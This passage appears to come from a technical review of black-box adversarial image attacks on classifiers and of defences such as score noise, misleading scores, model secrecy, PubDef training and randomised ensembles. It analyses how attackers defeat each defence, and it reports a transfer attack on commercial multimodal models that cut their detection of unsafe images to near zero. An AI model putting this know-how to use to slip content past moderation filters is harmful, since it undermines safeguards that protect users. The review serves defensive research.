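Qin and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong comparison is at most proportional to the noise divided by the loss gap. This upper bound limits how well the defence can work but doesn't guarantee that it works at all. Their experiments are better evidence. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the noise reduced accuracy from 74.9% to 73.0%. It raised the failure rate of untargeted attacks using up to 10,000 queries from 0% to 24.5% for NES, but only to 10.1% for Square Attack. The attackers had tuned their step sizes and averaged repeated answers.

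Byun, Go and Kim (2021) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that even a little noise stops most query attacks. Qin and colleagues object that such results overestimate the defence, because an attacker can use larger probes that stand out from the noise. In one of their CIFAR-10 tests, NES almost never failed once its probes were as large as the defender's noise.

### What noise does to the first image

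Noise affects the label as well as the scores. An image that fools the victim by a wide margin still succeeds, but one that would barely succeed without noise sometimes fails, and one that would barely fail sometimes succeeds. If these two borderline cases are about equally common, first-query success hardly changes. Noise would lower it only by damaging the pattern that makes the image transfer, and Qin and colleagues did not test transfer.

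Fresh noise also lets the attacker retry the same image. With σ = 0.5, an image that misses by 0.3 succeeds 27% of the time, and sending it three times gives a 62% chance of at least one success. The service could derive the noise from the image, so that identical images get identical answers, but changing a single pixel might get around that.

*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) counts an image as successful only if it fools the noisy model most of the time. That is a sensible measure of the model's robustness, but someone trying to get one picture past a filter needs to fool it only once.

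Their defence adds the noise to the network's internal features, the intermediate numbers computed from the picture, to disturb the attacker's comparisons more for the same loss of accuracy. From their analysis, they predict that the noise will confuse the attack most where the loss is sensitive to the features but not very sensitive to the pixels. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet before and after an untargeted Square Attack with 10,000 queries, at the higher of their two noise settings.

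| Model and noise | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, none | 74.2% | 0.0% |
| VGG-19, input | 71.4% | 17.8% |
| VGG-19, features | 71.2% | 22.2% |
| ViT, none | 79.2% | 0.0% |
| ViT, input | 77.1% | 60.9% |
| ViT, features | 77.2% | 62.9% |

Moving the noise inside the network helped a little here, but the choice of model mattered far more. Internal noise had a larger advantage for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, where accuracy after the attack was 58.4%, compared with 27.1% for input noise. These figures fell to 23.1% and 3.2% when the attacker averaged ten answers per image within the same budget of 10,000 queries.

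Noise can also disrupt label-only attacks, which spend most of their queries near the decision boundary, where the label changes easily. Against one such attack, SignFlip, input noise raised VGG-19's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 6.4% to 86.0%, and feature noise raised it to 76.5%. The noise lowered accuracy on unattacked images by almost three percentage points. The stored list should be less vulnerable to noise, because the attacker doesn't have to locate the boundary.

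### Scores that point the wrong way

Adding random noise to the scores can at most reduce an attacker's comparisons to chance, but a service that chooses its scores deliberately can make the attacker wrong more often than right. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called AAA, which changes only the model's output and not the model itself.

AAA divides the possible margins between the top two labels into intervals of length 6 and reflects each margin about the middle of its interval. If ℓ is the true margin and m the midpoint, the service aims to report

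$$\ell_{\text{reported}} = 2m - \ell$$

| True margin | 5 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported margin | 1 | 2 | 5 | −5 |

The reported margin rises as the image gets closer to fooling the model. Zero is a border between two intervals, so the method never changes the margin's sign or the label. It also adjusts the top label's confidence to match how often the model is right, which helps honest customers.

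With AAA, an ImageNet WideResNet-50 kept its 77% accuracy before the attack. After 2,500 queries of an untargeted Square Attack with a perturbation limit of 4, its accuracy was 62.5% with AAA and 9.3% without it. AAA makes most of the changes that would help the attack appear to raise the loss, so Square Attack rejects them and gets stuck.

A weight search would not get stuck like this, because the attacker always moves to one of the two new images. If the target label is the runner-up, AAA would report the earlier losses of 1.45 and 0.90 as 4.55 and 5.10, and the attacker would keep the wrong image but continue searching. Even an attacker who chose wrongly every time would have the first three images, which by the earlier estimate succeed on about 70% of photographs against VGG-19 and 88% against DenseNet-121.

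An attacker who suspects AAA could reverse every choice. On CIFAR-10, reversing Square Attack's rule reduced accuracy after 100 queries from 81.4% to 57.3%. Chen and colleagues countered this by replacing the reflection with a smooth wave, which kept accuracy at 78.3% under the ordinary attack and 76.4% under the reversed one. Neither version can mislead an attacker who chooses at random.

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies all the raw scores by the same random factor. If the factor is drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 10, an attacker comparing losses of 0.90 and 1.45 would choose wrongly 29% of the time. But the factor also scales every gap between two labels' scores equally, so an attacker who sees several precise probabilities could probably cancel it by comparing ratios of gaps.

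*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence in which the service computes the model's own gradient for each query and picks scores whose apparent slope points as far from that gradient as possible, while keeping the top label. The paper compares several defences on CIFAR-10 against an untargeted Square Attack with a perturbation limit of about 13 and at most 1,000 queries.

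| Defence | Loss of accuracy | Attack success | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.4% | 112 |
| Input noise | 1% | 80.5% | 179 |
| Noise on the raw scores | 0.6% | 64.1% | 114 |
| Random scaling | 0% | 47.3% | 91 |
| AAA, smooth version | 0.1% | 43.4% | 82 |
| Gradient confusion | 0% | 30.7% | 11 |

Gradient confusion did best here, although on a vision transformer AAA held the same attack to 26.7%, compared with 33.8% for gradient confusion. Gradient confusion also distorts the scores for customers who use them, which accuracy does not measure. On ImageNet, it moved an average of 0.29 of the total probability from some labels to others, about twice as much as AAA.

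The explanation is also incomplete. On ten ImageNet photographs, the angle between the apparent and true slopes was often near 50 degrees. By the paper's theorem, an angle that size misleads an attacker in about 28% of comparisons along small random steps, but following the apparent slope would still lower the loss. On CIFAR-10, AAA produced average angles of only 8 to 10 degrees, yet it too stopped most attacks. Square Attack takes large steps, so the slope at a single point may be a poor guide to how the loss changes over one of them.

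### Few-query attacks and the missing tests

Attacks that succeed against these defences tend to use few queries. Under gradient confusion, the successful attacks in the table averaged 11 queries. In the ImageNet test of AAA, Square Attack reduced accuracy from 77.2% to 63.1% in its first 100 queries and by less than one more percentage point in the next 2,400. Both results come from attacks that don't use surrogates and start with much weaker images than a weight search does.

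Chen and colleagues tested one attack that uses substitute models, QueryNet, which trains three networks to imitate the victim. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the accuracy of a model with AAA from 94.8% to 50.0% within 100 queries, while Square Attack reduced it only to 81.4%. Another 2,400 QueryNet queries lowered accuracy very little. The misleading scores apparently stopped the later search but did not prevent the early successes. The test can't show how many of those successes came from transfer alone.

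Both Qin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues exclude attacks with pre-trained surrogates, arguing that outsiders rarely have the victim's training data. This is a weak reason to ignore such attacks, because the Cloud Vision attack used public ImageNet models against a service with different labels and unknown training data, and still succeeded on most photographs. A private model may well resist targeted transfer better, but this needs to be tested.

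Nguyen and colleagues leave transfer from surrogates to future work, and the main experiments of Javeri and colleagues include no surrogate-based attack. So these studies do not show how well a weight search works against input noise, feature noise, AAA or gradient confusion. They also do not test any of these defences against Prior-OPT, which needs reliable labels near the boundary and might suffer badly from noise.

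A useful experiment would be to attack one victim with and without each defence, using the real scores, coin tosses and a stored list in turn. If a defence reduced the success of only the attack that uses the scores, it would be misdirecting the search without making the images less effective. If noise also reduced the success of the stored-list attack, it would be disrupting transfer, and first-query success should fall too.

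## Keeping the model secret, and training against public surrogates, 2017 to 2026

Besides limiting its answers, a service can keep details of its model secret. These include the parameters, the architecture, the training data, the list of labels and, if the service uses several models, which one answered. A search for ensemble weights depends on knowing some of these details much more than others.

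### What the attacker needs to know

Searching for ensemble weights doesn't require the victim's parameters, and having them would help little. When Cai and colleagues used the parameters to calculate each change to the ensemble weights, the attack did about as well as it did with queries. The parameters still have to stay secret, because an attacker who has them can drop the surrogates and attack the victim directly using its gradients.

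The attacker does not need to know the victim's architecture or training data, but surrogates work better when they resemble the victim, as the segmentation tests with matching backbones showed. Hiding the architecture forces the attacker to guess, but an ensemble of 20 varied networks covers many guesses at once, so secrecy does little to protect a standard network trained on ordinary photographs. A model that really differs from the public ones should be harder to attack, whether or not anyone knows how it differs.

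To push an image towards a target label, a targeted attack needs a surrogate loss for that label, and an ImageNet classifier has one only for its own 1,000 labels. If the target is "wedding" and no surrogate has such a label, the attacker has no loss to minimize. An untargeted attack avoids this problem because it only has to move the image away from the label the surrogates already give it.

Finally, the search compares the victim's answers to two images. The comparison means little if a different model answered each time.

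### An unknown commercial model in 2022

Cai and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, which keeps several of these secrets at once. They knew nothing about the service's model and little about its labels, which cover objects, places, activities, animal species and products. They randomly picked 100 photographs that the service labelled correctly and attacked them with their usual 20 surrogates and a perturbation limit of 12. They changed the top label of 91 photographs, with 2.9 queries on average.

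Hiding the model and the labels did not stop an untargeted attack. The result is weak evidence about targeted attacks, because any change of the top label counted as success. If a service ranks "dog" first and "mammal" second for a photograph, an attack that swaps them succeeds by this measure, although both labels are correct. Sending the same photographs with random noise of the same size as the attack's changes would show how often the top label changes without an attack.

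Untargeted attacks, which can produce any wrong label, can succeed far more often than targeted attacks, which must produce a chosen one. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, plain ensembles fooled a vision transformer about a third of the time with untargeted attacks and almost never with targeted ones. Even with untargeted attacks, Cloud Vision was harder to fool than the local victims, on which these attacks succeeded nearly every time, though with the higher limit of 16. Liu and colleagues' targeted attack on Clarifai, presented in 2017, came close to the target label for only 18% of the images.

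### Closed multimodal models in 2026

Targeted attacks on closed models have since become much more successful, and the best results come from attacks that use no feedback. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks multimodal language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. These models have no fixed list of labels, so the attacker chooses a target picture instead of a target label, then alters a source picture to try to make the model describe the target.

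O-Attack uses three public versions of CLIP as surrogates. CLIP has one network for pictures and one for text, trained together so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. The attacker changes the source picture so that its numbers move towards those of the target picture and its captions, and away from those of the original captions. The attacker doesn't need to know the target model's label list, because CLIP can represent anything one can photograph or describe.

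Earlier attacks of this kind compared only the output of CLIP's final layer. O-Attack compares several late layers, and randomly switches off parts of the surrogates so that the image doesn't come to depend on the details of one network. All three surrogates count equally, but the attack also penalises disagreement. In simplified form, the attacker maximises

$$S = \text{mean similarity to the target} - \lambda \times \text{variance of the similarities}$$

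where the mean and variance cover all the surrogates and several random crops of the picture. Suppose one perturbation gives similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on the three surrogates. The mean is 0.70 and the variance is 0.08, so with λ = 1 the score is 0.62. Another perturbation gives 0.68 on all three and scores 0.68, so the attacker prefers it despite its lower mean. With no answers from the victim to go by, O-Attack favours images on which the surrogates agree.

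Nie and colleagues took 1,000 source photographs from the same 2017 competition that supplied Cai and colleagues' test images, and paired each with a random target. The limit was 16. Each victim model described the altered and target pictures, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.5 counted as success. The table compares O-Attack with some earlier transfer attacks on the same victims.

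| Attack | Surrogates | 10 frontier commercial models | 14 other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| COA | 1 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| AnyAttack | 3 | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| M-Attack | 3 | 36.2% | 49.1% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 4 | 65.5% | 69.6% |
| O-Attack | 3 | 77.1% | 81.7% |

The commercial models included GPT-5.4 (77.2%), Claude 4.6 (81.6%) and Gemini 3.1 (80.9%). The lowest rate among the ten was 62.3%, on MiMo V2.5.

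A rating of 0.5 is a looser standard than an exact label, since descriptions of two different street scenes might reach it. But chance ratings that high are evidently uncommon, because COA and AnyAttack averaged below 3% under the same rule.

Nie and colleagues describe four of the ten commercial models as open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. O-Attack succeeded on these 77% of the time on average, compared with 81% for GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, whose parameters are secret. Secrecy gave no visible protection, as expected against an attacker who never uses the target's parameters. The results also suggest that the secret models are at least as similar to public CLIP networks as the open ones are.

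On six of the commercial models, the success rate rose from 60.0% with one surrogate to 81.4% with three, and a fourth added less than one percentage point. Lowering the limit to 8 reduced the success rate to 47.7%. Giving the target model more time to reason didn't protect it. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. These results are whole percentages, so the test may have used only about 100 pictures, in which case the difference could be chance. In a separate test of image moderation, the attack cut the share of unsafe pictures that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 65.7% to 1.0%.

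First-query success on these models is higher than BASES achieved on DenseNet-121 in 2022, although the two success criteria are very different. A search with feedback might still succeed on some of the remaining quarter. The victim model returns no numbers, but its description could serve as a rough score. O-Attack doesn't use this description.

### Training against the attacker's likely surrogates

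If a secret model is easy to attack because it resembles public ones, the defender can try to make it less similar. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to resist adversarial images made using public surrogates, and relied on other defences against other attacks.

They assume an attacker who can use any public model for the same task but can't train or fine-tune one. The attacker may send one or more finished images to the victim but can't run a query search, either because the service detects such searches or because a single failure would expose the attacker. A weight search also needs only public models, but it falls just outside these assumptions because it uses the victim's outputs.

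The training loss for a photograph x with the correct label y is

$$L(f(x), y) + \sum_i \pi_i \, L(f(x_i), y)$$

where f is the model in training, x_i is an adversarial version of x made on the i-th public source model, and the weights π_i set how much each source counts. In practice, picking one source at random for each training step worked about as well as anything else. Ordinary adversarial training makes its images on the model in training, so it has to keep making new ones as the model changes. PubDef's source models never change, so the defender can make all the images in advance. By Sitawarin and colleagues' estimate, this roughly halves the cost of a 50-pass training run.

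They sorted public models into four groups by training method: normal training, training to resist random corruption such as blur, adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel value, and adversarial training with a limit on the total change. They took one source from each group. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they left out the last group because they found almost no public models of that kind.

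For the test, they ran 11 untargeted attack methods on each of 24 public models, making 264 combinations. The table gives accuracy without an attack, then under the most successful combination.

| Victim | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.3% → 0.0% | 81.5% → 0.0% | 80.4% → 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained model | 85.3% → 68.8% | 68.8% → 32.8% | 63.0% → 36.2% |
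| PubDef | 96.1% → 88.6% | 76.2% → 50.8% | 78.6% → 63.0% |

On ImageNet, the best attack made the PubDef model misclassify about a fifth of the images it had classified correctly without an attack. The surrogate and the defended model were both ResNet-50s, so a defender might do better with an architecture that no public model uses.

### Would reweighting or new surrogates get past PubDef?

Sitawarin and colleagues tested attacks using ensembles of source models, but only with equal weights. They ran all 11 methods on each of three four-model ensembles. The best of these attacks left the target model with 91.7% accuracy on what must be CIFAR-10, so it was slightly weaker than the best single-model attack, which left 88.6%.

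Changing the weights might not help much either, because every image in a weight search still comes from public models. PubDef resisted most such images even when it had not trained on the surrogate or the attack method. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 90.3% under the attacks used in training and 88.6% under the worst of all 264 attacks. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.6% and 63.0%. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that perturbations from different public models largely combine a few common patterns. If so, a reweighted ensemble would mostly produce new mixtures of patterns that the victim already resists.

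On the other hand, the published accuracies are for an attacker who uses one combination for all photographs, and an attacker who can try several on each photograph must do at least as well. If three attempts on a photograph each had an independent 20% chance of fooling the ImageNet model, at least one would succeed 49% of the time. The chances surely aren't independent, so the true figure is probably lower. A weight search on a PubDef model would settle the question, and so would a count of the photographs on which at least one of the 264 attacks succeeded.

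New kinds of surrogate look more dangerous to PubDef than new ensemble weights. When Sitawarin and colleagues dropped either the corruption-trained source or the one with a limit on the total change from PubDef's CIFAR-10 training, accuracy under the worst attack fell by about 30 percentage points. Adding more models from groups already in the training raised it by only about one point. The training apparently has to cover each kind of surrogate, and it can't cover kinds that don't exist yet. The ImageNet training never included one of the groups, so an attacker who obtained a model from that group would already have an unfamiliar surrogate.

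An attacker might also bypass the defence by training a private surrogate, as Sitawarin and colleagues concede. The obvious choice would be another PubDef model, since the code is public. If the victim's parameters leak, an attack using the model's own gradients reduces its accuracy to zero.

Query attacks that don't use surrogates exploit a separate weakness. The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under Square Attack, with and without Qin and colleagues' random input noise.

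| Victim | No attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| PubDef with noise | 92.6% | 81.4% | 75.6% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| Adversarial training with noise | 85.2% | 80.7% | 76.5% |

With noise added, PubDef resisted the query attack about as well as an adversarially trained model with noise, and was seven points more accurate on ordinary pictures. These figures don't apply to a weight search, which relies much less than Square Attack on accurate comparisons and starts from a far stronger image. Most of PubDef's benefit against a weight search would have to come from its training, which weakens the starting image.

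### Robust models make better surrogates

Adversarially trained models are also useful to attackers. Suya and colleagues found in 2019 that fooling an adversarially trained victim requires adversarially trained surrogates. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, checked this on a larger scale by training 36 architectures adversarially and comparing them with normally trained versions. For the transfer test, they used four small architectures as surrogates, one at a time, and eight larger ones as victims. The attacks were untargeted, with a limit of 16 and no queries. The table gives the victims' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked ImageNet photographs, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

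| Surrogate | Normal victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Switching to hardened surrogates lowered the accuracy of hardened victims by 35 points and that of normal victims by six. The second result is surprising because in 2019 hardened surrogates did much worse than normal ones against a normal victim. The 2019 attacks were targeted and used small CIFAR10 images, which may explain the difference.

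In the bottom row, adversarial training even seems to make a victim weaker against hardened surrogates. That comparison is less reliable than the one between surrogates, because accuracy under attack also counts mistakes the victim would make anyway, and adversarial training usually causes more of those. Sitawarin and colleagues also found the opposite. Their adversarially trained ImageNet model kept 36.2% accuracy under the worst attack while the undefended one fell to zero, and half of their 24 surrogates were hardened or otherwise robust. Their adversarially trained model was the most robust public model of its architecture, whereas Awad and colleagues used a form of adversarial training that took less compute, and their high perturbation limit may have been more than the resulting model could withstand.

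The result gives attackers a reason to include hardened models in the ensemble, whereas Cai and colleagues used 20 standard classifiers. With a mixed ensemble, an attacker could also use the weight search to infer from the victim's answers whether the victim is hardened. The result is awkward for defenders as a group, because every published robust model can serve as a surrogate against the others.

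### Changing the training settings

A defender can also make a model less like its surrogates by changing the settings of ordinary training. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, studied four of these settings. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, had the clearest effect.

A low learning rate tends to produce a less smooth model, whose gradient changes abruptly between one picture and a nearby one. Such a gradient has little in common with a surrogate's. In their measurements, the typical cosine similarity with a normally trained surrogate fell from about 0.25 towards zero as the victim's learning rate fell. That makes transfer harder. But a less smooth model may also need only a small change to make a mistake, which helps a pixel-space query search. They cite this lower bound on the size of the change:

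$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{c}{\|g\|} - \frac{2\sigma c^2}{\|g\|^3}$$

Here c is how much the loss has to rise before the model makes a mistake, g is the gradient at the original picture, and σ is the strongest curvature of the loss there. With c = 1 and a gradient of length 2, the attacker needs a change of at least 0.45 if the curvature is 0.2, but this guaranteed minimum falls to 0.25 if the curvature is 1.

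Zimmer and Karame ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8. The transfer attack used ten surrogates trained with standard settings, and the query attack was a Square Attack with 500 queries. They then tried 100 combinations of settings for each type of victim, looking for one that resisted both attacks. "Tuned" below refers to the best compromise.

| Victim | No attack | Transfer attack | Query attack |
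|---|---|---|---|
| One model, learning rate 0.1 (standard) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| One model, learning rate 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| One model, tuned | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Seven models averaged, tuned | 90% | 47% | 46% |
| One model, adversarially trained | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Tuning is a large improvement on the standard settings, but an adversarially trained model was more robust to both attacks and only one percentage point less accurate without an attack. Tuning has the advantage of adding no GPU time to the final training run, while adversarial training can take up to 40 GPU-hours per model. On ImageNet, tuning reduced ordinary accuracy more than it improved accuracy under attack. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 20%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 69% to 47%.

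Zimmer and Karame ran the two attacks separately, so their results don't show what happens when an attacker combines surrogates with queries. The transfer column is probably the better guide to a weight search, which creates every image from the surrogates and uses few queries. But all ten surrogates had standard settings. An attacker who expected a victim with a low learning rate could train some surrogates the same way and might recover part of the lost similarity.

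### A victim made of several models

The hidden target model may itself be an ensemble that averages its members' scores or takes a vote. It still returns a single answer to the attacker, so the same search over surrogate weights works. Success depends on whether the same image fools most of the members.

Take three voting members, each of which a given image fools with probability p. If the members fail independently, the image fools at least two of them with probability

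$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

The probability that the vote fails is 10% when p is 20%, but 90% when p is 80%. Voting lowers the probability of failure when members usually resist and raises it when they usually fail. If the members share all their weaknesses, they fail together and the probability stays at p.

Zimmer and Karame averaged the scores of several CIFAR-10 models trained at the standard learning rate. In one version, they trained every model on all the data, starting each from different random weights. In another, they split the data among the models.

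| Members | Same data: no attack → transfer attack | Divided data: no attack → transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% → 0% | – |
| 3 | 95% → 0% | 92% → 7% |
| 5 | 96% → 0% | 89% → 45% |
| 7 | 96% → 0% | 86% → 63% |

Seven members trained on the same data resisted transfer no better than one. Dividing the data among them helped a great deal, but lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points with seven members. Zimmer and Karame attribute the gain to differences between the members and to their being less smooth. However, each member also saw fewer than 6,000 images, and a single model trained on that few might resist transfer too, so testing one would have been a useful control. The protection also depended heavily on the learning rate. With seven members, doubling the rate reduced accuracy under attack from 63% to 47%, and doubling it again reduced accuracy to 17%.

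Researchers have also trained ensembles so that an attack on one member fails on another. Sitawarin and colleagues tested two such methods, DVERGE and TRS, both combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, DVERGE kept 59.6% accuracy under the worst transfer attack and TRS kept 66.7%, compared with 68.8% for the single adversarially trained model and 88.6% for PubDef.

A service can instead pick one member at random for each query. Sitawarin and colleagues analysed this as a game in which the attacker chooses a surrogate and the defender chooses a model. They trained four models, each against images from one public source. If both sides choose their odds as well as possible, the defender's average accuracy is 73.0%. To see why it isn't higher, suppose there are two models, each 95% accurate against its own source and 50% against the other. An even mixture is then only 72.5% accurate against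 either source. A single model trained against all four sources scored between 90.4% and 96.3% on each, so combining the training worked better in this test than picking among models at random.

Random selection does make the feedback less reliable. With four equally likely models, the two images in a round of weight search reach the same model only a quarter of the time. In the other rounds, the difference between the losses reflects the models as well as the images. Even if the attacker did no better than chance in those rounds, it would choose wrongly in at most 37.5% of all rounds, provided that it chose correctly whenever both images reached the same model. By the earlier estimates for VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, the attack keeps most of its success even when every choice is random.

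As with fresh noise, an image that failed once may also succeed when the attacker sends it again. Suppose the service has five models, and compare a vote with a random choice:

| Models the image fools | Majority vote | Random model, one query | Random model, same image three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Fails | 20% | 49% |
| 2 of 5 | Fails | 40% | 78% |
| 3 of 5 | Succeeds | 60% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | Succeeds | 80% | 99% |

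With random selection, an attacker who needs to succeed only once can resubmit an image until it reaches the one model it fools, whereas a vote makes resubmission useless and requires the attacker to fool three models. Assigning each account to a fixed model would stop the repeats, but it would make the feedback consistent again, and a second account might reach a different model. Changing the model once a day would hardly affect a weight search, which takes minutes.
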